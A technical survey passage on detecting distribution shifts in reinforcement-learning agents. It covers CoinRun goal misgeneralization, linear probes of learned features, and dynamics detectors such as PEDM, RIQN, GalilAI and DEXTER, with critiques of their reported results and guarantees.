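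This variance was higher in the swapped grid than in the original throughout training. Dropout, an alternative that gets varying estimates by randomly switching off parts of one network, did not reliably distinguish the two grids.

The grid was an easier case than CoinRun, although its swapped target resembles the moved coin. The target's position varied during training, the network received it as a separate layer of input, and the agent had to use it to earn its reward. In CoinRun, a network could earn the same reward without using the coin. Several value estimates that all depended on the wall would agree wherever the coin was, so their variance probably wouldn't reveal the shift either.

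### Do the features contain the coin?

To find out how much better a detector could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies on levels with randomly placed coins, which a designer usually can't do in advance of the shift. At each step, a reference policy chose between the agent's action and the expert's. One policy received the raw image and the other the agent's penultimate features. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert alone.

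| Input to the reference policy | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The image-based policy consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The feature-based policy asked for help near ledges, whether or not a coin was there. This was still a good strategy because many of the coins lay on ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

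The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion. A policy trained for reward may learn to rely on ledges because they are easy to learn from, even if its input also contains a faint trace of the coin. The different request rates don't establish it either, since they could arise from differences in surroundings between the parts of a level with a coin in view and the parts without one.

A linear probe would be a more direct test. As *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) explains, such probes test what information is present in a network's internal states. Here, the probe would estimate the probability that the image contains a coin from the feature vector h:

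P(coin | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The experimenter would fit the weights w and the constant b on images labelled "coin" or "no coin", then measure the AUROC on new levels. The best test images would come in pairs identical except for the coin, so the probe couldn't rely on ledges or walls. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that no linear rule of this kind could find the coin, though a more complex rule might. If the features were identical for both images in every pair, no detector using only those features could find the coin.

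A successful probe would show that the network contains information about the coin, which is enough for a detector, but it would not prove that the agent uses that information. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) makes this distinction and tests for use by editing a network's internal numbers and checking whether its actions change. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) also applies linear probes to robot models to monitor them as they run.

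Trinh and colleagues report no such probe of their agent, but some of the evidence from experiments on related agents supports them. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels and found that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The actor and the critic shared most of their network, so one might expect a prominent representation of the coin to have affected the estimates.

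Other results suggest that the penultimate features retain some trace of the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the far right missed the visible coin less often. If a visible coin changes an agent's actions, it must also change the penultimate features, because the network computes the actions from them. The effect was small, and these agents came from different training runs than Trinh and colleagues' agent.

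In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a more specific trace in another CoinRun agent. In the third of its five convolutional layers, which process the image region by region, one combination of activations responded strongly to coins and contributed to the critic's estimate of the chance of success. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background once triggered this response, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%. The final layer computes both this estimate and the action logits from the same 512 activations, so the false coin must have changed those activations too.

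But the shape was next to a wall, and in ordinary levels coins and long walls appear together. The network may therefore have responded to a coin beside a wall more than to coins in general. The features in its later layers were also much harder to interpret.

A maze experiment shows that an agent can represent an object and still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the top right corner instead. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined 128 channels, or maps of numbers, about halfway through the agent's network and found 11 that tracked the cheese.

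They then replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at a key junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the agent used the cheese's location, even though it did not always go there. During training, however, the cheese's position had varied within a five-by-five corner of the maze, so the agent needed to see the cheese to find its exact position. The CoinRun agent had less need to see the coin, which was always beside the wall.

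The evidence suggests that the learned features encode the coin weakly or only in some contexts, rather than not at all. Deep SVDD could still miss a moved coin, because the small change it causes in the features is easily lost among larger changes caused by ledges and enemies.

### What distance and uncertainty measure

Monitoring features instead of pixels can avoid alarms about irrelevant changes. CoinRun's backgrounds and ground colours vary from level to level without affecting the right action. A detector that reads pixels has to allow for all this variation, while a well-trained network may have already removed much of it from its features. If a new background doesn't change the features, it doesn't change the agent's action probabilities either, so an alarm would usually serve no purpose.

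The same property causes the problem with the coin. During training, running right would have been the correct action whether or not the image showed a coin on a ledge. Once the coin can lie on a ledge, the correct action depends on whether it is there. The features reflect what mattered under the old task, so they suit changes that don't alter the task. What a network discards may also depend on how it was trained. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) investigates this by comparing how PPO and DQN, a value-learning algorithm, represent a game state and its mirror image.

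Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue more generally against using either features or output uncertainty. Feature-based methods measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and uncertainty-based methods measure how unsure the model is about which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that a better scoring rule can't fix this mismatch.

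In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it recognised with 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance between features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues separate two causes of such failures. The features may not distinguish the new inputs from the old, or they may do so in only a few dimensions, whose effect on the distance score is hidden by irrelevant ones. To tell these causes apart, they trained a linear classifier on features from both normal and foreign images, much like the probe that could settle the coin question. The classifier's error estimates the error that no feature-based detector could avoid. On a difficult set of foreign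 images, the classifier fell more than 5% short of the maximum AUROC, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data.

Irrelevant dimensions also hurt detection. Keeping only the most useful dimensions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the foreign images, and the best dimensions for one set made detection worse on others. If the CoinRun features do contain a faint trace of the coin, Deep SVDD likewise cannot give that trace more weight without examples of moved coins.

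Uncertainty scores can flag normal inputs and miss shifted ones. A classifier may be unsure how to label a normal photograph that shows several objects, yet label a foreign image confidently. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated ambiguous normal photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Similarly, an agent may be unsure at a junction where either route works, yet confident as it runs past a coin.

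According to Li and colleagues, using several models or a probability distribution over a model's weights does not remove the difficulty. These methods measure uncertainty that comes from limited training data. That uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the amount of normal data grows, but foreign inputs still exist.

The strength of this argument against features depends on what the alarm is for. An operator who wants to know whether the agent's decisions are still reliable may prefer a detector that ignores a new background. Li and colleagues themselves note that many applications need models that cope with mild changes instead of flagging them. The moved coin changes the distribution and also makes the agent's decisions wrong, so a detector should flag it whichever of the two the operator wants to monitor.

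One remedy is to vary the coin's position during training, so that representing the coin helps the agent earn reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for an agent to fetch them anywhere. Both changes should also make the coin easier to find in the network's features, but neither group tested a detector on the retrained agents.

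This remedy requires the designer to guess which detail of the task will change. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in new combinations to see which details they had learned. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and preferences from early in training often persisted after the agents had learned a new goal. A detector that relies on the agent's learned features is most likely to miss a change in a detail the agent has learned to ignore.

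## Dynamics: simulated robots whose physics changes

Some shifts don't show in any single observation, so a detector that scores one image or one set of features at a time can't find them. Suppose a system has two states and switches between them with probability 0.9 at each step in training, but 0.1 in use. Either way, it spends half its time in each state, so such a detector has an AUROC of 0.5.

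A detector that reads transitions can catch the change quickly. If the system stays in the same state, that step is nine times as probable under the new conditions as under the old ones. If it switches, the step is nine times as probable under the old ones. Since the system now stays put in 90% of steps, the average evidence for the change at each step is

0.9 · ln 9 − 0.1 · ln 9 = 0.8 · ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats

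A nat is a unit of evidence, the natural logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, or about three steps, since two stays in a row give odds of only 81 to 1 and three give 729 to 1. An occasional switch cancels a stay, so the average wait is 3.75 steps.

Some realistic faults can't be detected from a single reading. In one fault from Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, the detector receives the robot's state from up to ten steps earlier. Each delayed reading looks normal on its own, so a detector must also use earlier readings or actions to detect the delay.

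The two-state calculation is a simple case of Wald's sequential probability ratio test. As Aljaafari and colleagues explain, the test updates the ratio with every new data point and stops when it crosses an upper or a lower boundary. The user sets these boundaries from the tolerable error rates. But the user also needs to know the probabilities before and after the change, and a robot's designer seldom knows what will change. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) instead looks for changed transition probabilities in the sequences of states that an agent visits. Another alternative is to learn the normal dynamics, predict each next state and treat a large prediction error as a sign of a shift.

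### How PEDM scores a transition

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a predictive detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). They ran a trained policy for 50 episodes under normal conditions. They then trained five neural networks on 90% of the data, each with different starting weights and its own random resample of the transitions.

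Each network takes the current state and action as input. For every number s′ in the next state, it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². Training minimises

½ ln σ² + (s′ − μ)² / 2σ²

The first term penalises unnecessarily high variance, and the second penalises confident mistakes. The variance therefore represents randomness in the environment, while differences between the five networks' predictions reflect gaps in the data.

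In use, each network draws 200 guesses at the next state from its predicted distribution, which makes 1,000 guesses in total. After the robot has acted, the detector compares them all with the state that actually followed. The anomaly score is the error of the best guess:

score = min over guesses ŝ of (1/n) · Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − s′ᵢ)²

Here n is the number of values in the state. With the minimum, one good guess is enough for a low score. Haider and colleagues found that the minimum worked better than the mean, median or maximum. With unlimited guesses, one would land close to any outcome, so even abnormal outcomes would score low, but they did not see this problem with 1,000 guesses.

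Haider and colleagues also tried the variance of the guesses as the score. Its AUROC was only 0.49 in one simulator and 0.48 in another, compared with 0.96 and 0.89 for the minimum error. They suspect that the networks often make the same mistake with the same confidence. The variance also depends only on the state and action before the transition, so the detector never compares the prediction with what happened.

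A third option was the probability density of the observed next state. It came within one percentage point of the minimum error when the state had five numbers but fell nine points behind when it had 23. Haider and colleagues attribute the gap to the geometry of high-dimensional distributions, which also makes an image's probability density a poor measure of its familiarity.

### Four robots and five disturbances

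The tests used four simulated robots, which were CartPole (a cart that balances a pole), HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), and two arms, Reacher and Pusher. Haider and colleagues tested five kinds of dynamics shift: they changed the mass of the robot's parts, multiplied its actions by a constant, added a constant to them, added random noise to them, or applied a steady force to one part of the body.

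Each disturbance began at a random step and lasted until the end of the episode. The severe versions changed the original values by up to 100%. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the disturbances, with 100 episodes per disturbance. LSTM is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, and RIQN is an older recurrent predictor.

| Detector | Uses actions? | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
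|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian density | No | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours | No | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| LSTM | No | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| LSTM | Yes | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| RIQN | No | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| PEDM | Yes | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

PEDM's lead was largest in CartPole, where the policy lost only 2% of its reward. The policy corrected the disturbances so well that the cart stayed in familiar states, which leaves little change for a distance-based detector to measure. The same action still has a different effect, though, and PEDM can detect that as prediction error. In HalfCheetah, where reward fell by 15%, distance from the nearest training states was almost as good a signal as PEDM's prediction error.

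Access to the actions explains only part of PEDM's lead. Giving the LSTM the actions raised its CartPole score from 0.55 to 0.64, still far below PEDM's 0.96. A trained policy usually chooses much the same action in the same state, so a predictor can partly infer the action from the state. On HalfCheetah, Haider and colleagues found that the ensemble and the predicted variance both contributed to PEDM's performance.

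Haider and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues in their robot-arm tests, compared late abnormal steps with early normal ones. This may also have favoured PEDM. In CartPole and Pusher, the robot starts with a short movement to a stable position. These first steps are normal but rare in the training data, so density-based detectors give them high anomaly scores. When Haider and colleagues changed the physics or the actions by 1%, the Gaussian detector's AUROC was 0.27 in CartPole and 0.23 in Pusher. The same effect probably lowered the other detectors' AUROC under severe disturbances.

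PEDM has this problem too. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) found in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that its scores differ significantly between early and late steps even when nothing is wrong. But when they compared scores at matched times, PEDM had the highest average of the eight detectors in their benchmark's first test.

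Under the 1% disturbances, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance. The policy's reward changed by no more than 1%, so Haider and colleagues considered these misses acceptable. On Reacher, they also varied the strength of the force and found that PEDM performed well even when the reward fell only slightly.

Setting the threshold was harder. The main rule was to use the highest score in five normal episodes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal steps that the detector catches, was 0.92 in CartPole but only 0.60 in HalfCheetah. Using the average normal score as the threshold in HalfCheetah would have raised the F1 to 0.83.

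HalfCheetah's episodes last 1,000 steps and Pusher's last 150, so the highest score came from 5,000 steps for HalfCheetah and 750 for Pusher. Under the conformal rule, the highest of n scores corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1 in n + 1, so Haider and colleagues in effect set a target of 1 in 5,001 for HalfCheetah and 1 in 751 for Pusher. A fixed percentile would have avoided this difference.

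### RIQN: prediction without actions

Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* introduces RIQN, a recurrent implicit quantile network. The network predicts each number in the next observation from all earlier observations but not the actions. It outputs a set of samples, and the anomaly score is their average absolute distance from the actual observation. Replacing the network's recurrent memory with a fixed window of recent observations lowered the AUROC in Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, from 0.89 to 0.78.

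Danesh and Fern tested RIQN on seven simulators with eight faults. Four faults affected the sensors. The other four changed the dynamics through wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity, and altered body parts or engines. In six of the seven simulators, RIQN's AUROC was at least 0.98 for sensor faults but 0.78 to 0.84 for dynamics faults. Yet the dynamics faults generally did more damage. In LunarLander, for example, the average reward fell from 213.5 to 124–186 under sensor faults and to 81–118 under dynamics faults.

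Predicting further ahead helped detect a slowly drifting sensor, because the error had time to build up. It did not help detect changed dynamics, and a detector that predicts ten steps ahead must wait ten steps to check each prediction. RIQN's false-positive rate was between 7% and 17%, which Danesh and Fern considered far too high for practical use.

RIQN's AUROCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.67 in Haider and colleagues' tests, much worse than in Danesh and Fern's. This may be partly because Danesh and Fern trained it on 10,000 normal runs per simulator, while Haider and colleagues used 45. On the original sensor faults, PEDM scored above RIQN's published average in three simulators and below it in four, but Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the published results.

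They did not compare the two detectors on Danesh and Fern's wind and gravity faults. They describe the older benchmark as containing only observation noise, possibly because its code page, *Anomalous RL Environments*, lists only the four sensor faults.

### When a transition is hard to predict

Prediction error can be large even when the dynamics haven't changed. Mittag and colleagues list possible causes: a normal transition may have several quite different outcomes, the network may be too small, or the effects of some actions may be hard to learn. For example, a lander in free flight is easier to predict than one whose leg is about to strike the ground.

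PEDM's predicted variance doesn't fully solve this problem, because the score is a squared error that isn't divided by the variance. Suppose the model correctly predicts that one transition's outcomes are ten times as spread out as another's. The sampled guesses and the real outcome then both vary ten times as much, so the typical score is 100 times as high, although both transitions are normal. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms on the more variable transition may miss a real change in the less variable one. One remedy is to compare each score with normal scores from the same time step, as Mittag and colleagues do in their own detector, ACTI.

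A change can also be hard to detect when the system is unpredictable. Suppose the two-state system had switched with probability 0.5 in training, and the probability then fell to 0.1. A perfect model of the training dynamics gives every transition a probability of 0.5, so a score based on that probability stays the same whatever the system does. Only a detector that combines several steps would detect the change, from long runs without a switch. Aljaafari and colleagues argue that prediction-error methods in general miss correlations across time, and correlated sensor noise is a known weakness of PEDM.

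### Familiar physics in unfamiliar places

The opposite problem arises when the physics is unchanged but the state is unfamiliar, for example when a push sends the lander into a corner it rarely visits. A good model still predicts each transition accurately there, so the detector raises no alarm, even if the policy never learned to fly back.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) assumes that this rarely happens. It uses DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a policy together with a world model, which predicts future observations and rewards. The detector raises an alarm when the prediction error for either observations or rewards departs from its normal value. Because the policy and the world model learn from the same data, the paper assumes that a high prediction error also means the policy is unsure.

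That is plausible for a network that extrapolates badly. But free flight follows the same laws everywhere, while the right action depends on where the landing pad is, so a dynamics model may generalise further than the policy. An alarm based on prediction error would then miss states where the policy fails but the model still predicts accurately. A separate check on the state and action, such as the Mahalanobis distance of the pair from the training data, can detect these states.

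### Changes the agent never touches

A detector that only watches the agent can detect a change in physics only if the agent's behaviour reveals it. If a lander's left engine fails, for example, every transition remains normal until the policy fires that engine. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) proposed in *GalilAI* that the agent carry out experiments instead.

One example is an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in various crosswinds and then loses an engine. It might mistake the failure for a strong crosswind and increase the fuel flow, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might swing the nose from side to side and infer from the poor response that an engine is damaged.

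GalilAI first trains in many environments that differ in one known property, such as the mass of a block that a robot has to lift. Other properties, such as the condition of the robot's motors, stay constant. In a new environment, the method then takes three steps:

1. It finds the training environments that look most similar. If the robot fails to lift a block, these are the ones with heavy blocks.
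2. It searches for a sequence of actions whose results divide the new environment and its closest matches into two well-separated groups. The search maximises the smallest distance between results in different groups, minus the largest distance within each group.
3. If the new environment ends up in a group of its own, GalilAI classifies it as OOD.

If the block really is heavy, no experiment should clearly separate it from the other heavy blocks. But if the block is light and a motor is broken, some movement should produce a different result from the one heavy blocks give.

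Sontakke and colleagues tested GalilAI on a three-fingered robot and on three simulated walking or running robots, with ten random seeds for each combination of settings. When training had varied the blocks' mass and the test changed how often the three-fingered robot received sensor readings, GalilAI detected every change and raised no false alarms. In this robot's other tests, which changed the motors' damping or the blocks' mass, it again raised no false alarms but often missed small changes.

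Detection was also weaker for the walking and running robots when the physics changed only slightly from training. GalilAI performed poorly on HalfCheetah and on a one-legged hopper when their mass was 0.8 or 1.2 times the normal value, and it had limited success when gravity was close to 9.8. As a baseline, Sontakke and colleagues trained networks to predict transitions in the old and new environments and measured how much the predictions differed. This method either detected fewer changes or raised many false alarms.

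The experiments that GalilAI found often made physical sense. To detect wind, a robot used its body as a sail. To detect a change in its mass regardless of friction, it did headstands, which avoided horizontal movement. To detect changed gravity regardless of its mass, it let itself fall.

With only ten runs per setting, even ten detections out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as about 74%. The method also needs access to the training environments to carry out the same actions there, and it classifies a whole environment instead of raising an alarm at a particular step. Most importantly, a headstand that may be harmless in a simulator could damage a real robot. Active experiments are therefore better suited to checks before work begins, or to machines that can test themselves safely, than to an aircraft that is already landing.

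### Can a detector guarantee detection?

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, by Prashant, Easwaran, Das and Yuhas, presents a detector meant to catch both changed dynamics and unfamiliar states, and claims a guarantee. The detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses the next state into a short code, then rebuilds it from that code and the current state. The fixed policy determines the action from the current state, so the action isn't a separate input.

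An autoencoder should reconstruct transitions badly if they were rare in training, whether the physics has changed or the agent has reached unfamiliar states. But unlike PEDM, it receives the actual next state as part of its input, so it may reconstruct an abnormal state well, as image autoencoders sometimes do.

Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 test episodes in each of four simulators. Half used the training environment. In the other half, they randomly disturbed the actions or randomly chose the physical parameters. To test detection of unfamiliar states, they compared transitions in frequently visited states with those in rare ones, such as states with high velocities. The table gives the AUROCs.

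| Simulator | Changed dynamics: autoencoders | Changed dynamics: PEDM | Unfamiliar states: autoencoders | Unfamiliar states: Sedlmeier and colleagues' uncertainty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.852 | 0.850 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.936 | 0.877 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.797 | 0.823 |
| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.771 | 0.755 |

The autoencoders beat PEDM in all four simulators, though only slightly in Ant. PEDM scored 0.691 in CartPole, far below the 0.96 in Haider and colleagues' tests, probably in part because the randomly chosen parameters are sometimes close to the training values. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so none of these results tests the guarantee.

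To set the alarm threshold, Prashant and colleagues run the policy for M steps in the training environment and sort all 5M reconstruction errors (five per step) from smallest to largest. The user chooses a number δ between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the error at position δ · 5M in the sorted list. A transition triggers an alarm if all five of its errors are at or above the threshold. They state that this guarantees a true-positive rate (the share of OOD transitions that trigger the alarm) of 1 − δ.

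The procedure doesn't support that claim. If δ is 0.05, only about 5% of normal errors lie below the threshold, so about 95% of errors on new normal transitions will reach or exceed it if they come from the same distribution as the calibration data. For a detector with one autoencoder, this 95% is a false-positive rate. The calibration data contain no shifted transitions, so they can't determine how often the detector will catch one.

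The 95% figure would carry over to shifted transitions if shifts never made errors below the threshold more common. That may be true of much stronger gravity. It may not be true of calmer air, which can make the next state easier to reconstruct, and Prashant and colleagues' LunarLander tests allow the wind to drop to zero. Even if the assumption holds, requiring all five autoencoders to agree weakens the bound. If each error falls below the threshold 5% of the time, at least one of the five may do so up to 25% of the time, so the guaranteed rate drops to 75%.

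A larger δ doesn't help. With δ at 0.95, one autoencoder raises false alarms on about 5% of normal transitions, but the guaranteed detection rate is also only 5%, which an alarm that went off at random in 5% of steps could achieve. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several autoencoders to reduce false positives.

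The error seems to come from a reversed scale. The paper introduces conformal prediction with scores that are high for familiar data, and accepts data whose scores lie above the δ threshold. Reconstruction errors are low for familiar data, so the threshold should be at position (1 − δ) · 5M instead. That would give the standard conformal guarantee, a false-positive rate of about δ or less, although the dependence between successive steps of a run would complicate it, as usual.

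No threshold can guarantee a high detection rate for every shift while keeping false alarms rare. Suppose the two-state system's switching probability changed from 0.9 to 0.899. For any detector that reads one transition at a time, the alarm rates before and after the change would differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. To catch 95% of the shifted transitions, it would have to raise an alarm on at least 94.9% of the normal ones. A useful detection guarantee would have to specify a minimum shift size or rely on a detector calibrated with examples of the shifts it covers.

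## Correlated sensor noise: the DEXTER experiments

PEDM, which predicts each next state from the current state and action, scores every transition separately, so it can miss a fault that is small at each step but persists over many. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which causes a run of similar errors instead of random misreadings. They built tests with such errors and developed DEXTER, a detector that reads ten steps at a time.

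Persistent errors can do more damage than random ones of the same size. Suppose a steering sensor has an independent random error at each step, with a standard deviation of one degree. Over ten steps the errors partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2 degrees, whereas a constant error of one degree adds up to ten degrees.

According to Nasvytis and colleagues, earlier tests mostly used noise drawn independently at each step, or fixed changes such as altered gravity. This is slightly unfair, because *Anomalous RL Environments* also includes sensors that drop to zero, multiply their readings by a constant or drift. But those faults change the size of the readings, whereas in the new tests noise is present from the start and only its pattern over time is meant to change.

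### Noise with a memory

The noise comes from an autoregressive model, in which each value depends on earlier ones:

Yₜ = φ₁Yₜ₋₁ + φ₂Yₜ₋₂ + εₜ

Here ε is a fresh random number at each step. When both coefficients are zero, each noise value is independent of the earlier ones. In the "1-step" setting, only φ₁ is above zero, so each value resembles the one before. In the "2-step" setting, only φ₂ is above zero, so the odd and even steps form two separate series and neighbouring values are unrelated.

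Nasvytis and colleagues illustrate the model with a coefficient of 0.95, at which an error in the 1-step setting halves in about 14 steps. Such an error is more like the slow wandering of a sensor's readings than a smudge on a lens, which stays until someone cleans it off.

| Test family | Where the noise enters | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| ARTS (time series) | The observation is a single number consisting only of noise | None |
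| ARNO (noised observation) | Added to what the agent observes: an observation shift | CartPole, Acrobot, Reacher |
| ARNS (noised state) | Added to the true state before each transition: a dynamics shift | CartPole, Reacher |

The ARNO and ARNS experiments used policies trained under uncorrelated noise at three levels, which lowered the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%. At a random step in each test episode, the noise became correlated and stayed so until the end. The reward losses were measured under uncorrelated noise, so they don't show how much further harm the correlation did.

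### Did the noise also grow?

Correlation can make noise larger. If ε has variance σ², the variance of the 1-step noise eventually settles at

σ² / (1 − φ²)

With φ at 0.95, the variance is about 10.3σ², and the same holds for the 2-step noise. The typical error would then be 3.2 times as large as before. A detector that looked only at each reading's distance from zero would reach an AUROC of 0.81 in ARTS, so the test would be a poor measure of how well detectors pick up correlation.

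Nasvytis and colleagues write that the magnitude of the noise stays constant and only its correlation changes. They generated the noise with the Python library statsmodels, whose generator lets users set the standard deviation of the random input but not that of the resulting series. Keeping the overall variance fixed would take an extra rescaling step, which the paper doesn't describe.

PEDM's results suggest that the variance did not rise tenfold, at least in ARTS. PEDM was trained on uncorrelated noise, so it could learn only that the current reading doesn't help predict the next. Its error therefore depends only on how unusual the next reading is by itself. Correlation doesn't affect that if the variance is fixed, so PEDM's AUROC should be 0.5. It was 0.51 for 1-step noise and 0.50 for 2-step noise. With a tenfold rise in variance, a well-trained PEDM should have scored roughly 0.75.

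### From ten readings to a score

DEXTER stands for Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations. It works as follows:

1. It cuts normal runs into windows of ten steps.
2. For each number in the state, a library called tsfresh computes features of the ten values, such as their median, their number of peaks, their correlation with earlier values and their frequency spectrum. Aljaafari and colleagues put the count at 794 features.
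3. It fits a separate isolation forest to the features of each number.
4. In use, it takes the latest ten states, scores each number with its own forest and averages the scores.

For LunarLander, with its eight numbers, this would mean eight forests and 6,352 features at every step.

An isolation forest is a set of random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature and a random cut-off between that feature's lowest and highest values, and splits the data there. Unusual points need fewer cuts to separate from the rest. Among the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, for example, the first cut isolates the 10 two times out of three, while isolating the 3 always takes at least two cuts. Points that need fewer cuts on average get higher anomaly scores.

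DEXTER builds its trees from normal data only, which limits how high the score can go. If the highest normal value of a feature is 10, then 10, 20 and 2,000 all fall on the same side of every cut and get the same score. The forest can flag a window as unusual, but it can't measure how far outside the normal range the window lies.

### Adding up small excesses

A slight rise in the score may be too small to trigger an alarm at any single step. DEXTER+C therefore adds up the excesses with CUSUM, a cumulative-sum method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

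Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Aₜ is the current DEXTER score and Ā is the average score in normal runs. Suppose Ā is 0.4, the threshold is 1.0, and a fault raises the score to 0.5. Each step adds 0.1, so the sum reaches the threshold after ten steps. A single spike to 0.9 would add only 0.5 and wouldn't trigger an alarm. The reset at zero prevents a long period of below-average scores from building up a deficit that would delay a later alarm.

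In a normal run the excesses average zero, but the sum can still climb by chance, especially in a longer run. Many versions of CUSUM, including the one Mittag and colleagues give in OOD-RL-Bench, also subtract a small slack at every step. A slack of 0.05 would pull the sum down in a normal run, but the alarm in the example would take 20 steps instead of ten.

Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of normal episodes should raise an alarm. Their published algorithm probably misses this target, because it calibrates the threshold on a sum without the reset that the detector uses in operation. Suppose a normal episode has ten scores of 0.3 followed by ten of 0.5, and 0.4 is subtracted from each score before it is added to the sum. Without the reset, the sum falls to −1 and then returns to 0, so it never exceeds 0. With the reset, which stops the sum from falling below 0, it reaches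 1.0. A threshold calibrated without the reset can therefore be much too low, and some of the reported detections may be false alarms.

### Where each detector did better

The table gives average AUROCs, with the number of settings in brackets. The last two rows use the disturbances to physics and actions in CartPole and Reacher that Haider and colleagues designed for PEDM. OCD is a statistical method for detecting changes in the mean of a data stream.

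| Test | DEXTER | PEDM | OCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS (2) | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| ARNO (18) | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ARNS (12) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Minor disturbances (10) | 0.74 | 0.65 | not tested |
| Severe disturbances (10) | 0.65 | 0.93 | not tested |

In ARTS, DEXTER scored 0.89 for 1-step noise and 0.83 for 2-step noise. It was the best detector in 17 of the 18 ARNO settings and 11 of the 12 ARNS settings, though it averaged only 0.60 in ARNS on Reacher.

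DEXTER+C took 19.8 steps to detect the 1-step noise in ARTS and 28.0 to detect the 2-step noise, while PEDM with the same CUSUM rule detected neither within 200 steps. Faster detection is possible in principle. With a coefficient of 0.95 and fixed variance, each reading supplies on average −½ ln(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 1.16 nats of evidence for the correlation, so a detector given the coefficient and the starting step would reach odds of 100 to 1 in about four steps. DEXTER is given neither, because it uses a wide range of features so as not to favour one kind of fault.

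PEDM did detect 1-step correlation in ARNO on Reacher, scoring between 0.81 and 0.87, but it scored about 0.50 for 2-step noise. Its prediction starts from the current noisy reading, so the size of its error depends on how the noise in that reading relates to the noise in the next. Only the 1-step correlation changes this relation. It is unclear why PEDM showed no similar advantage in CartPole and Acrobot, though the noise levels were matched by their effect on reward and may have differed in size.

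PEDM detects severe disturbances better than DEXTER because, as in Haider and colleagues' tests, the disturbances show up in the effects of actions, and DEXTER doesn't take actions as input. In CartPole, DEXTER averaged 0.62 and PEDM 0.96.

DEXTER's lead on minor disturbances is harder to accept. Its AUROC in CartPole was higher for minor disturbances (0.72 to 0.76) than for severe ones (0.55 to 0.71). Nasvytis and colleagues say that DEXTER needs a longer window than PEDM, but that doesn't explain why a larger change should be harder to detect. The cause may be that they report whichever is higher, the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, so a detector whose scores fall after a change gets the same credit as one whose scores rise.

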